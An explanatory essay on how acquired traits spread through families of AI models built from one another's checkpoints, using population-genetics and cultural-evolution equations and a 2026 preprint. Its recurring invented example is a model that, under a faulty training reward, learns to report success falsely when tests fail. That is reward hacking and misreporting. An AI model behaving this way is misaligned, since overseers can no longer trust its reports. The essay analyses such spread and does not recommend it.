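# Lamarckian inheritance and the speed at which traits spread through AI lineages

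## What it means for AI systems to inherit acquired traits

In Lamarckian inheritance, parents pass on to their offspring traits that they acquired during their lifetimes. It is named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, who argued in 1809 that such inheritance could turn one species into another. Biologists later rejected it for nearly all animals. Something close to it is routine in artificial intelligence, because engineers build new models from old ones, and the new model starts with what the old one learned.

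Inheriting acquired traits can speed up their spread. A population that relies on chance mutation has to wait for a useful variant to appear and for its carriers to outbreed the rest, while a model can acquire a trait in one round of training and every later copy will have it. Harmful traits can spread the same way. The time saved depends on a few quantities that researchers can measure, at least in principle.

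### A small family of models

A language model is a neural network. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, is an ordinary computer file that anyone who has it can copy exactly, run or train further.

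An invented family of five models shows how descent works. A company trains a model called Ash from random starting weights and publishes the checkpoint. A hospital group trains Ash further on medical questions to make Birch, and a software firm trains Ash further on programming tasks to make Cedar. Engineers call this further training, on new data or new rewards, fine-tuning. A hobbyist then averages the weights of Birch and Cedar, number by number, to make Dogwood. This is called merging, and it gives a model more than one parent. Finally, the software firm fine-tunes Cedar for customer support to make Elm.

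Suppose Cedar's training rewarded programs that only appeared to pass their tests, and Cedar developed a habit of reporting success when the tests had failed.

| Model | Made from | Method | Generation | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | random weights | full training | 0 | no |
| Birch | Ash | fine-tuning | 1 | no |
| Cedar | Ash | fine-tuning | 1 | acquired |
| Dogwood | Birch and Cedar | merging | 2 | uncertain |
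| Elm | Cedar | fine-tuning | 2 | present at the start |

A lineage is a chain or tree of models in which each came from an earlier one, and a generation is one step of descent. How long a generation lasts varies widely. A merge may take minutes, while a company may wait a year before building on an old checkpoint. If Cedar's habit appears in many kinds of task, not only programming, it is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Elm starts with the habit because its initial weights are Cedar's, and its own fine-tuning may strengthen the habit, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Dogwood is harder to predict because each of its weights is the average of the corresponding weights in a parent with the habit and a parent without it.

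*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with three lineages that began from one small language model and ran for six generations. Each child started with its parent's adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanging base model. That adapter was then trained on a new skill and passed on to the next generation.

### Blind mutation and inherited learning

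In evolution by blind mutation and selection, variants arise without regard to their usefulness, and the useful ones spread only because their carriers leave more descendants. Kronfeldner (2005), in *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*, distinguishes two things that biologists deny when they call mutation blind: that the environment instructs an organism to produce the variant it needs, and that the causes that produce novelties are statistically correlated with the causes that select among them. Mutations can be blind in both senses without being equally likely. An engineer could breed models blindly by adding random noise to a thousand copies of Ash, testing them all and keeping the best. Fine-tuning is not blind in either sense, because the examples that define success also determine which way the weights move.

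Lamarck set out his alternative in two laws. *Lamarck's Two Legacies*, by Lamm and Jablonka, quotes them and restates them in modern terms. The first law is that an animal's organs grow stronger with use and weaker with disuse. The second is that offspring inherit these changes, provided that both parents, or at least the individuals that produce the young, have them. Most naturalists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Darwin, took it for granted that acquired traits pass to offspring. Lamarck did not originate this belief; his contribution was to use it to explain how new species arise.

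Animals mostly lack this route because learning and reproduction happen in different cells. In the early 1890s the German biologist August Weismann separated the germ line (eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them) from the soma, the rest of the body, and held that changes in the soma do not affect the germ line. A rat that learns a maze changes its brain but not the DNA in its eggs or sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012) describes exceptions, including chemical marks on DNA that cells copy along with the DNA, and experiments on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, whose offspring inherited surgical changes to the structures on its surface. *Paramecium* is the closer parallel to a model because the cell that changes is also the cell that divides. Training likewise changes the same file that the next developer copies, and the next model does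 not have to start from a separate, protected file.

This route works only when somebody reuses weights. If the company behind Ash trains its next model from new random weights, nothing in Ash's weights passes on, though the company's data and methods, and text that Ash wrote, may.

Lo and Zhao (2026) model this contrast mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Their Darwinian individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and only the mix of individuals changes. Their Lamarckian individuals also learn from the environment and pass on the improvement. Selection acts in both cases, so Lamarckian inheritance adds to the Darwinian mechanism.

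### The dispute over the word "Lamarckian"

Social scientists have long called human culture Lamarckian because people teach their children what they have learned. The philosopher of biology David Hull objected in 1982, and *Dismantling Lamarckism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) extends his argument. The argument distinguishes a genotype, the inherited instructions, from a phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from them. Inheritance is Lamarckian only if a change in the phenotype is written back into the genotype and then passed to offspring. Hull held that a pupil who learns a recipe receives the recipe itself, and that ideas are the counterparts of genes rather than of bodily traits, so no acquired trait has been written into anyone's instructions. The idea spreads from person to person much as a virus does, and biologists don't call the spread of a virus Lamarckian.

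Hodgson and Knudsen accept that people copy habits as well as ideas and that practice turns behaviour into habit, but they argue that this does not make the copying Lamarckian. The learner imitates what the teacher visibly does, whether or not it has become a habit in the teacher. The teacher's forming a habit is the step that would make the process Lamarckian, and it contributes nothing to the transmission.

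When a trait is stored in weights, the write-back step does contribute to inheritance. The weights can be treated as the genotype and the model's behaviour as the phenotype. During fine-tuning, Cedar produces outputs, and the training program scores them and uses the scores to change the weights. The software firm then copies the changed weights to make Elm. Elm has the habit Cedar acquired only because of that earlier change to the weights. This meets Hodgson and Knudsen's definition, under which an acquired property must enter a genotype that passes to the next generation.

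It also answers one of Hodgson and Knudsen's main reasons for doubting that such inheritance could exist in nature. They argue that to write a longer neck back into the genes, the environment would have to act like an expert redesigner of software, changing only the instructions that govern necks. Training does a rough version of that job by calculating which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error. But the same weights serve many behaviours, so a change aimed at one can shift others; Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a faulty translation in which a stretched neck leads to larger feet. Two more of their warnings apply to AI systems. A Lamarckian system passes on injuries as readily as improvements, so damage done to Cedar in training reaches Elm too. And a genotype that adjusts too quickly to present conditions can lose what earlier generations had stored in it.

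Hull's objection still applies when text is copied. AI agents can pass one another written notes and instructions, and a note is an idea in his sense. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is an intermediate case. If an instruction in the prompt makes Cedar answer in rhyme, and a developer trains a new model on those answers, the new model acquires a habit of rhyming although Cedar's weights never changed. The new model has imitated a behaviour that had not become a habit in Cedar, and Hodgson and Knudsen refuse to call such imitation Lamarckian.

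The habit reaches Elm just as quickly whether Elm counts as Cedar's child or as Cedar itself, continued under another name. A stricter critic could prefer the second description and deny that a weight file is a genotype, since nothing develops from it as an animal develops from an egg. Hodgson and Knudsen joke that a giraffe born with its mother's full neck would not fit in the womb, and conclude that a Lamarckian offspring cannot begin where its parent ended. Elm begins exactly where Cedar ended, so on this view it is less Cedar's child than Cedar itself. The objection has some merit as a matter of definition, but it concerns how to count individuals.

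### Change within a lineage and spread through a population

As Kronfeldner explains, Lamarck also supposed that all members of a species respond to the same surroundings in the same way, so that the species changes because each individual does. She calls this transformational evolution, a term she takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. In Darwin's variational evolution, the proportions of different types can change even if individuals do not. Model families do not fit Lamarck's pattern, because models that share an ancestor do not all get the same training. Birch never acquired Cedar's habit, and we cannot predict from the speed at which Cedar acquired it how common it will be among Ash's descendants in two years.

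Two speeds therefore matter. The first is how fast a trait changes along a single line of descent. Suppose each generation closes, and passes on, a fraction λ of the remaining gap between the trait's current level and the level that training pushes it towards. If training pushes models towards giving false reports in 80 per cent of failed tests, and λ is 0.5, a line that starts at zero reaches 40 per cent after one generation, 60 after two and 70 after three.

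The other speed is how fast the carriers' share of the population grows. The usual measure is the selection advantage s, the proportion by which carriers leave more descendants than non-carriers in one generation. If s is 0.1, carriers leave 11 descendants for every 10 left by non-carriers. A trait that starts in 1% of models then takes about 48 generations to reach half the population, and one that starts in 10% takes about 23. If carriers leave twice as many descendants (s = 1), a trait that starts in 1% of models reaches half the population within seven generations.

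Either speed can be high while the other is zero. Cedar may acquire its habit in an afternoon, but the share stays tiny if nobody builds on Cedar. A trait that Ash had from the beginning can spread with no further learning because many developers choose Ash as their starting point. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the experimenter never removed a lineage, so skills accumulated down each line with no difference in reproduction.

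Theorists of cultural evolution call the two causes guided variation, in which individuals learn, change what they inherited and pass on the changed version, and biased transmission, in which some variants are copied more readily than others. In model families, people do most of the copying, and they can spread a trait without wanting it. If Cedar writes better programs than its rivals, developers will build on it and get its false reports along with its programming skill. The habit of false reporting then has a positive s, even though developers didn't choose Cedar for it.

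Learning can also make a trait more common even if it has no reproductive advantage, when many developers fine-tune unrelated models on the same data or with the same faulty reward. A trait's initial rarity therefore matters less when learning is heritable. Lo and Zhao prove for their model that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long when well-adapted individuals are rare at first, and that inherited learning removes this dependence on initial rarity. They present the result as a quantitative form of Farmer and Belin's 1991 prediction that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones.

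### Two meanings of "fixed"

In population genetics, a trait is fixed when every member of a population carries it, but outside genetics "fixed" usually means that nobody can remove the trait. A trait in a model family can easily be fixed in one sense and not the other. All of Ash's descendants might open their answers with the same stock phrase, and an hour of fine-tuning might remove it from any of them. Elm might be the only model with a disposition that survives every attempt to train it away.

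Checkpoints make the two meanings of fixation differ more. An animal population that has lost a variant must wait for a new mutation or a migrant to bring it back. A software firm that finds false reporting in all its current models can return to Ash, if somebody kept the file, and build again from there, but it loses everything useful that the later generations learned. Fixation in this sense describes which models exist or are in use at a given time, while resistance to removal has to be tested on each model by trying to remove the trait.

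### What one would have to measure

Predicting how fast a trait would spread through a real family of models requires λ, s, the share of models that carry the trait at the start, and the length of a generation. These should be easier to measure in model families than in human culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports the philosopher William Wimsatt's complaint that ideas and technologies have no stable counterpart to a genome or germ line, and that an idea can have one cultural parent on one occasion and a whole community on another. A checkpoint, by contrast, is a definite file with a definite number of parents, although its makers may not disclose them.

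To estimate the starting share, the investigator defines the population and tests a sample of its models for the trait. Counting published models can give a very different share from counting conversations, because one popular model may handle more conversations than ten thousand obscure ones. For λ, the investigator gives parent and child the same test and measures how much of the parent's remaining distance to the target the child has covered. This is simple when an experimenter chose the target, but harder for a disposition that nobody intended, because the target must then be estimated too. For s, the investigator counts the descendants of carriers and non-carriers over the same number of generations, comparing models of similar skill and popularity to learn whether the trait itself makes models more likely to be copied.

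The contribution of Lamarckian inheritance is the difference between two predictions for the same family, one with the measured λ and one with λ set to zero. If the difference is small, selection accounts for most of the spread, or later training erases most of what a parent learned. Multiplying the predicted number of generations by the length of a generation gives the calendar time. Seven generations take fourteen weeks if developers build on each other's models every two weeks, and seven years if they do so once a year.

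## What cultural-evolution models say about speed

The distinction between guided variation and biased transmission comes from mathematical work on human culture. Its founding books are Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Both use a method from population genetics. They treat a society as a population in which each person carries some variant of a belief, skill or tool, and work out how the share of each variant changes over time. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017) lists the processes in the two books beside any genetic counterparts. A preference for effective variants corresponds to natural selection, and random copying errors to mutation. Guided variation has no genetic counterpart in the list, so its equation describes what inherited learning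 adds.

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also modelled the routes by which a trait can spread. In animals, genes pass from parent to offspring, but a person can learn from an unrelated elder, someone of the same age, or a teacher with many pupils. A popular checkpoint resembles that teacher, since any number of developers can build on it at once.

### Why selection starts slowly and learning does not

Let p be the share of a population that has a certain trait. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, derives the equation for biased transmission from random encounters. Each person meets one other and may switch to that person's variant if it seems better or if that person is more successful. The trait spreads only when somebody without it meets somebody who has it, and the chance of such a meeting is proportional to p(1 − p). If s measures how much more readily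 people switch to the trait than away from it, p changes by s·p(1 − p) in each round. Geneticists, economists and epidemiologists derived the same equation independently.

In a family of AI models, the encounter is a developer's choice of which model to start from. If carriers leave 1 + s descendants for each descendant of a non-carrier, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 1 + s every generation. The share of carriers, p, then changes by exactly s·p(1 − p)/(1 + s·p) per generation, or about s·p(1 − p) when s is small.

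In Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, each newcomer copies a random member of the previous generation, which on average leaves the trait's frequency, p, unchanged, and then learns for itself. If a newcomer without the trait has a probability λ of learning it, p rises by λ(1 − p). As in a single line of descent, learning closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, which here is 1 − p.

Selection is slow when a trait is rare because there are few carriers to copy. With p = 0.001 and s = 0.1, selection adds about one carrier per 10,000 members in the first generation. Learning is fastest then, because nearly everyone lacks the trait and can acquire it without meeting a carrier. With λ = 0.1, learning adds about 1,000 carriers per 10,000 members in the same generation. When s and λ are equal, learning adds about 1/p times as much as selection does. This ratio falls to two when half the population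 has the trait, and to one as the trait approaches fixation.

The generation counts below are calculated from these equations, with s = λ = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.001, not taken from a study. In the last column, selection acts before learning in each generation.

| Share reached | Selection alone | Learning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 generations | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 73 | 7 | 6 |
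| 90% | 96 | 22 | 15 |
| 99% | 121 | 44 | 27 |

Selection takes 48 generations to bring the trait from one half to 99%, and learning takes 37. Most of the difference between them therefore arises while the trait is rare, and the rarer the trait is at the start, the larger the difference. From a start of one in a million, selection takes 145 generations to reach one half, while learning still takes seven. Lo and Zhao's result about initial rarity has the same cause. Adding selection to learning helps more later, saving one generation on the way to one half but 17 on the way to 99%.

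These counts assume that no one switches from the better variant to the worse one. Henrich's learning model allows for such mistakes. In each round, a person gets one noisy piece of evidence about which variant works better, and switches only if the evidence is strong enough. A farmer might sow a small patch of new wheat and keep the old variety unless the patch yields clearly more. In a bad season, the better wheat can look worse, and a farmer who had adopted it may give it up. If 10% of those without the better variant adopt it in each round and 2% of those with it drop it, its share settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. Henrich finds that when people demand less evidence, the better variant reaches its final share sooner, but that share is lower because people make more mistakes. Fine-tuning could likewise remove a habit from some descendants while instilling it in others, and then even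 fast learning would not lead to fixation.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the contributions of selection and transmission in any population, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Give each member a number z for its trait and a number w for how many descendants it leaves, and let W be the average of w. Let Δz be the difference between a member's z and the average z of its descendants. Then:

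change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w·Δz)/W

Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when members with a high z tend to leave more descendants. E is the average over all members. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change during transmission.

For a trait that a model either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average of z is p. If carriers leave 1 + s descendants and non-carriers leave one, the covariance equals s·p(1 − p). If a fraction λ of the non-carriers' descendants learn the trait, the average of w·Δz equals λ(1 − p). The total change in p is therefore (1 − p)(λ + s·p)/(1 + s·p), the formula used in the last column of the table.

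The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of the trait. When all members are alike, the variance is zero, and selection changes nothing however large s is. The transmission term can still change the trait's frequency. For example, if none of a thousand exact copies of Ash reports success falsely, choosing the best as parents cannot produce the habit, because the copies are all alike. If all thousand then get the same faulty reward and λ is 0.1, about a hundred of their children will have the habit, without any selection among the copies.

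Price's equation is true of every population by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone supplies values for w and Δz. But an investigator who knows the parent of every model in a family and has tested all the models can calculate the equation's two terms to find how much of a trait's spread came from the choice of parents and how much from training.

### When learning favours a trait and selection opposes it

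Suppose that a common training method teaches models to report success falsely, and that developers who notice the habit avoid building on those models. Carriers now leave a proportion s fewer descendants than non-carriers. Learning adds λ(1 − p) in each generation, and selection takes away s·p(1 − p). When both forces are weak, the net change is:

(1 − p)(λ − s·p)

The factor 1 − p is never negative, so whether the trait grows or shrinks depends on the sign of λ − s·p. If λ is at least as large as s, λ − s·p stays positive until p reaches 1, and the trait becomes fixed even though developers select against it. If λ is smaller than s, the trait grows while p is below λ/s and shrinks while p is above it, so it settles at λ/s. With λ = 0.02 and s = 0.1, it settles at 20%. Starting from 0.1%, it passes 10% after seven generations and 19% after 33.

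Avoiding carriers does little at first because there are few to avoid, while training turns non-carriers into carriers. Avoidance also cannot push the share of carriers below λ. Even if nobody builds on a carrier (s = 1), training gives the habit to 2% of each new generation, so only a change in the training can lower the share further.

This equilibrium is similar to mutation–selection balance in genetics, with the mutation rate in place of λ. If a harmful mutation arises in one birth in a million, and s is 0.1, selection holds the mutation to about one individual in a hundred thousand. Inherited learning can make a disfavoured trait far more common because λ can be thousands of times larger than a mutation rate.

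Once every model has the trait, selection cannot reduce it, because no models without it remain. A checkpoint from before the trait appeared can reintroduce them. If λ is smaller than s, the checkpoint's descendants will spread until the trait's frequency falls back to λ/s. If λ is larger, training will give those descendants the trait faster than selection can remove it.

Developers can also favour a trait that training tends to remove. If training removes it from a fraction m of carriers in each generation, p changes by about p[s(1 − p) − m] per generation. The trait dies out if m is larger than s, and otherwise settles at 1 − m/s, which is 80% for m = 0.02 and s = 0.1. Henrich gives a human case in which copying seems to have outweighed experience. Bottle-feeding spread through poor countries even though, under the conditions there, it led to more infant illness and death than breast-feeding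 did.

### Adoption curves in human societies

Henrich used the difference between the two equations to ask which process is stronger in human societies. If people mostly copy one another, the share of adopters should rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-curve. If people mostly learn for themselves, the share should rise fastest at the start and then level off, which Henrich calls an R-curve. When both processes operate, growth is fastest at p = (s − λ)/2s. The curve is an S only if this value is above zero, which requires s to be larger than λ. Henrich's own condition has the same form but corrects for how often people copy and how often they experiment.

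He compared these shapes with a literature of more than 3,000 studies of how new practices spread. The great majority of the curves are S-shaped. In two farming communities in Iowa, hybrid maize took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 99%. R-curves are uncommon, but they occurred when doctors with few professional contacts began prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline and when Japanese macaques began washing potatoes. Henrich concluded that human behaviour spreads mainly through biased copying.

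Adoption in Iowa started more slowly than simple copying would predict, and Henrich attributes this to conformity, a tendency to copy whatever most people do. Conformity works against any trait that fewer than half the population has. He replaces s with b(1 − a) + a(2p − 1), where a is the strength of conformity and b is the trait's appeal apart from its popularity. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the total is negative when the trait's share is below 27.5% and positive above that, so copying alone would eliminate a rare trait. Practitioners who pay people to adopt something new report similar thresholds, often between 20 and 30%. Learning can carry a trait past the threshold because it keeps supplying carriers while copying removes them. With these values, any λ above about 0.004 is enough. If developers prefer whichever base model most others use, they may hold back a new trait in the same way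 until enough of them have independently trained it into their models.

The evidence against the simplest learning model is strong, but the evidence for Henrich's general conclusion is weaker. He matched the shapes of curves and did not estimate s or λ for any case. He also acknowledges that the literature covers only practices that spread. Some researchers had built learning models that yield S-curves when people differ in their aversion to risk. Henrich objects that these models produce S-curves only if the differences follow particular patterns that nobody had evidence for. His own learning model did not produce S-curves when he added the variation that is a popular explanation for them, in which a few people are bold, most are average and some are cautious.

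We can't infer from his conclusion about people which force is stronger in AI lineages. A wheat farmer gets about one noisy comparison a year, whereas a single training run can score a model's answers on thousands of tasks. So λ can be much larger for models than for farmers, and traits under direct training may follow R-curves.

### Traits that come along with success

People who copy successful people often cannot tell what made those people successful. Henrich calls this kind of copying prestige bias, and gives the example of Americans who would wear a certain cologne because the basketball player Michael Jordan wore it. In the Netherlands, small farmers copied the methods of prestigious large farmers even when those methods clearly did not suit a small farm.

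The covariance in the Price equation covers this case because it depends only on whether carriers leave more descendants, not on why. Suppose that 20 models in a family of 100 are good programmers, and that each of these leaves two descendants while every other model leaves one. Half of the good programmers and 10% of the rest falsely report success. These 18 carriers leave 28 of the 120 descendants, so the habit's share rises from 18% to 23%. Measured as before, s is about 0.39, although the habit itself doesn't affect anyone's choice.

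This kind of spread has a ceiling. If descendants inherit both traits unchanged, half of the good programmers will always have the habit, so the share of carriers levels off at 50% once good programmers have replaced all the others. In general, an unhelpful trait ends up as common as it was among the winners at the start. If the winner is a single model, either every later model has the trait or none does. A trait that puts developers off can also spread if the skill more than makes up for it. If skill raises the number of descendants by 20% and the habit lowers it by 5%, skilled models with the habit still leave 14% more descendants than unskilled models without it.

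Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, doubts that people follow prestige so mechanically. He thinks they use it as one clue among several, and that it is decisive only when they have little else to go on. The fame of Renaissance masters did not stop younger painters from making more portraits in which the sitter looks straight at the viewer, a style people tend to find attractive. People also trust an expert only on some subjects.

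Developers can be just as selective when they choose a model, since they can test it first. But it is harder to copy only some of a model's traits than only some of a person's. A farmer can adopt his neighbour's seed without his plough, while a developer who copies Cedar's weights gets all its traits. To remove an unwanted one, the developer has to know it is there and train the model further.

### The objection from cultural attraction

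Dan Sperber and other cultural-attraction theorists criticize Boyd and Richerson's separation of learning from copying. They hold that people reconstruct what they see and hear instead of replicating it, and that these reconstructions tend towards forms people find easy or appealing, called attractors. Morin compares this to a photocopier that makes each copy a little darker than the last. If someone keeps copying the copies, they eventually come out black, and the machine then reproduces the black sheet perfectly.

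Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi had argued that this is guided variation under another name, because individuals change what they inherit in a consistent direction and pass on the result. Morin concedes that the data often fit both descriptions. The direct gaze might have become more common in portraits because painters copied the most successful pictures, or because each painter modified his elders' style.

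But he rejects the reduction, because guided variation requires learning and copying to be independent processes, with learning producing changes and copying preserving them. Medieval scribes do not fit this scheme. They used their knowledge to restore what they thought was the correct text, which repaired real mistakes but also introduced many of their errors. The same process therefore preserved the text in some places and changed it in others, depending on what the scribe found on the page.

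If Morin is right, an investigator cannot apply a λ measured for one trait to another. The photocopier has a λ of zero for a black sheet and a high λ for a white one. Fine-tuning may well also have a high λ for one habit and zero for another.

Selection can determine which ideas prevail even when attraction strongly shapes them. Henrich and Boyd (2002) modelled ideas that vary continuously, with learners who pull each idea strongly towards one of several attractors. *Modeling Cultural Evolution* (McElreath and Henrich, 2006) explains that this strong pull turns a continuous range of ideas into a few distinct types. Even a weak tendency to copy successful people then determines which type prevails.

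Cultural-evolution models also show that inaccurate copying need not destroy the differences on which selection depends. Suppose every learner observes two teachers, misjudges the behaviour of each by a separate error with variance e, and adopts the average of the two observations. The population's variance V becomes (V + e)/2 in the next generation. Over many generations it settles at e, where errors create new differences as fast as averaging removes them.

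This reply explains where a population ends up, but it explains little about how soon it gets there. With a weak preference of s = 0.01, a type that starts at 1% of the population takes about 460 generations to reach one half, whereas ideas can converge on a strong attractor within a few generations. Over short periods, then, the direction in which learners transform what they receive can matter more than whom they copy. The reply's argument also requires at least two attractors, because with only one, everybody converges on it and no variation is left for selection to act on.

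### Measured rates of change

Researchers can measure the overall speed of cultural change whichever description is right. *The cultural evolution of technology* describes speed as the big difference between cultural and genetic adaptation, and most modellers have assumed the same. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested this systematically. He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from archaeological studies, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of houses, and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

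Perreault expressed each rate in darwins, the difference between the natural logarithms of the final and initial sizes, divided by the time in millions of years. A pot whose rim widens from 10 to 11 centimetres in a century changes at about 950 darwins. The average was 4,709 for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these averages can be misleading because change looks faster over short intervals. Over long ones, increases and decreases partly cancel out, and many traits stop changing once they work well enough. He therefore fitted a statistical model that compares the two kinds of rate over equal intervals.

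| Interval | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Culture was faster at both intervals, and its lead grew with time. Perreault also compared change per generation, leaving out the fossils and counting 20 years as a human generation. Culture was again faster, over every interval.

These rates combine the effects of all causes, so they cannot show how much of culture's greater speed comes from guided variation rather than from biased transmission or learning from people other than one's parents. The sample also has biases. When a style changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people replaced them. Perreault used only cases with continuity in one place, and so may have missed the fastest cultural changes. Some of the quick changes in animals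 may be direct responses to food or climate rather than genetic evolution, and including them would overstate the speed of biological evolution. Nobody knows whether the size of pots and arrowheads changes at the same pace as customs, institutions or computers.

A later comparison by a team that included the biologist Armand Leroi found that modern culture and animals change at nearly the same pace. Perreault objected, as Inside Science reports, that the animals in that study have generations of about one year, and that the useful comparison is with a species that reproduces as slowly as humans do. At the same yearly rate of change, a culture changes as much in one human generation as a finch population does in twenty finch generations. The team had no data on computers or phones, and Leroi expected computers to evolve much faster than living things.

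## A 2026 model comparing three ways for AI systems to adapt

The cultural-evolution equations treat a trait as something a model either has or lacks. Lo and Zhao instead study a trait that varies by degree, namely how often a model takes one action rather than another. They compare three ways a population can adjust such a trait after its environment changes. The first is selection alone. The second is selection with inherited learning, the counterpart of guided variation. The third, agent-directed evolution, adds a search in which a system makes several variants of itself and keeps the best one.

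Lo and Zhao's paper is a preprint dated November 2026, circulated before peer review. It contains theorems and simulations but no experiments on AI systems. They disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive several of the results and prepare drafts. Readers can check the main numbers in the paper's worked example by hand.

### Two actions and a shared environment

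Lo and Zhao leave the two actions abstract. Suppose, for example, that a model facing an unclear request can either answer at once or ask a question first. In each generation only one of these actions succeeds. Each copy that chose it leaves m descendants, and the other copies leave none. The same action succeeds for every copy, as it would if one large customer's preference decided which copies everybody built on. Answering at once succeeds with probability p in each generation, regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

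A lineage's behaviour is a number f, the share of its copies that answer immediately rather than ask. A lineage of N copies has m·f·N descendants if answering succeeds, and m·(1 − f)·N if asking succeeds.

With p = 0.6, a single copy does best by always answering at once, which succeeds 60% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time asking succeeds instead. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, so that 60% of the copies answer and 40% ask. A randomly chosen copy then succeeds only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but some copies survive in either state. Biologists call this bet-hedging.

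### Growth regret

A lineage with the wrong f grows more slowly than it could. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret. It is the expected logarithm of the lineage's growth factor at the best f, minus the same quantity at its actual f, and it works out as:

growth regret = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The logarithms are natural. This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when f equals p.

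In Lo and Zhao's example, p changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. A lineage that had adapted perfectly to the old environment still has f = 0.40, so its regret is 0.6·log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.6), or 0.081. In the long run, it shrinks relative to a lineage with f = 0.60 by about 7.8% per generation, because e^(−0.081) is 0.922. If the two lineages started at the same size, the first would typically be about a tenth as large as the second after 28 generations.

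Near the optimum, growth regret is roughly (f − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Regret depends on the square of the gap between f and p, so reducing it to 1% of its original value requires reducing the gap to about a tenth of its original size.

### Two lineages and three mechanisms

When the environment changes, a share q of the population already has the new best behaviour, 0.60. Lo and Zhao call these copies and their descendants the adapted lineage, which keeps that behaviour throughout. Everyone else belongs to the maladapted lineage, which starts at 0.40. The population's regret depends only on its average behaviour, and the distance of that average from the new optimum is:

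(1 − q) × (gap between the maladapted lineage's behaviour and the optimum)

A population can therefore adapt by replacing the maladapted lineage or by improving it.

Under selection alone, the maladapted lineage's gap stays at 0.20 and only q changes. The ratio of adapted to maladapted copies grows by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) in each generation where answering succeeds and shrinks by the same factor in each generation where asking succeeds. Answering succeeds more often, so the ratio rises in the long run.

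With inherited learning, the maladapted lineage also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap each generation. λ combines how much a copy learns with how faithfully it passes that learning on. Selection weakens as the two lineages become more alike.

In agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage begins each generation by making n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap to the optimum, between zero and a limit ρ. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and that variant then learns as before. A low ρ represents a hard problem. If ρ is 0.5, for example, no variant can close more than half the gap.

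### Long-run rates

Lo and Zhao's theorems give how fast regret eventually declines under each mechanism. The last column uses their example, with λ = 0.10 and one variant per generation at ρ = 0.5.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.16 |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 |
| Selection, inherited learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.82 |

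Here Δ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, which equals the maladapted lineage's initial regret, 0.081. If carriers of a trait have a constant selection advantage s, the corresponding quantity is log(1 + s). G is the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.21, regret falls by about 19% per generation, and at a rate of 0.82 it falls by about 56%.

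The factor of two comes from the square in the formula for regret. Selection eventually shrinks the maladapted lineage's share by 7.8% per generation, and learning shrinks the lineage's gap by a fraction λ. Without the square, learning therefore has the higher long-run rate if λ is above 0.078, or in general above 1 − e^(−Δ). The growth advantage Δ does not appear in the rate for inherited learning because the advantage disappears as the maladapted lineage improves.

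### The worked example

Lo and Zhao start the adapted lineage at one copy in 10,000 and simulate 200,000 histories. The table gives the average number of generations needed to reduce regret to a given percentage of its initial value.

| Remaining regret | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

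To reach the 1% mark by selection alone, the adapted lineage has to grow from one copy in 10,000 to about 90% of the population, which means the ratio of adapted to maladapted copies must rise by a factor of about 91,000. Each generation multiplies this ratio by either 1.5 or two thirds. The two cancel out, so the lineage needs 29 more generations of the first kind than of the second. On average, six in ten generations multiply the ratio by 1.5 and four by two thirds, for a net gain of two. At that rate, it takes 145 generations to reach the mark.

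The adapted lineage takes about 115 of these generations to make up half the population. Lo and Zhao call the delay caused by starting rare the "seed penalty." It is proportional to log(1/q)/Δ, where q is the starting share, so making the adapted lineage ten times rarer at the start adds about 28 generations but does not change the long-run rate. Once the adapted lineage is common, selection takes 15 more generations to cut regret from 1% to 0.1%, not much longer than the 11 that learning takes.

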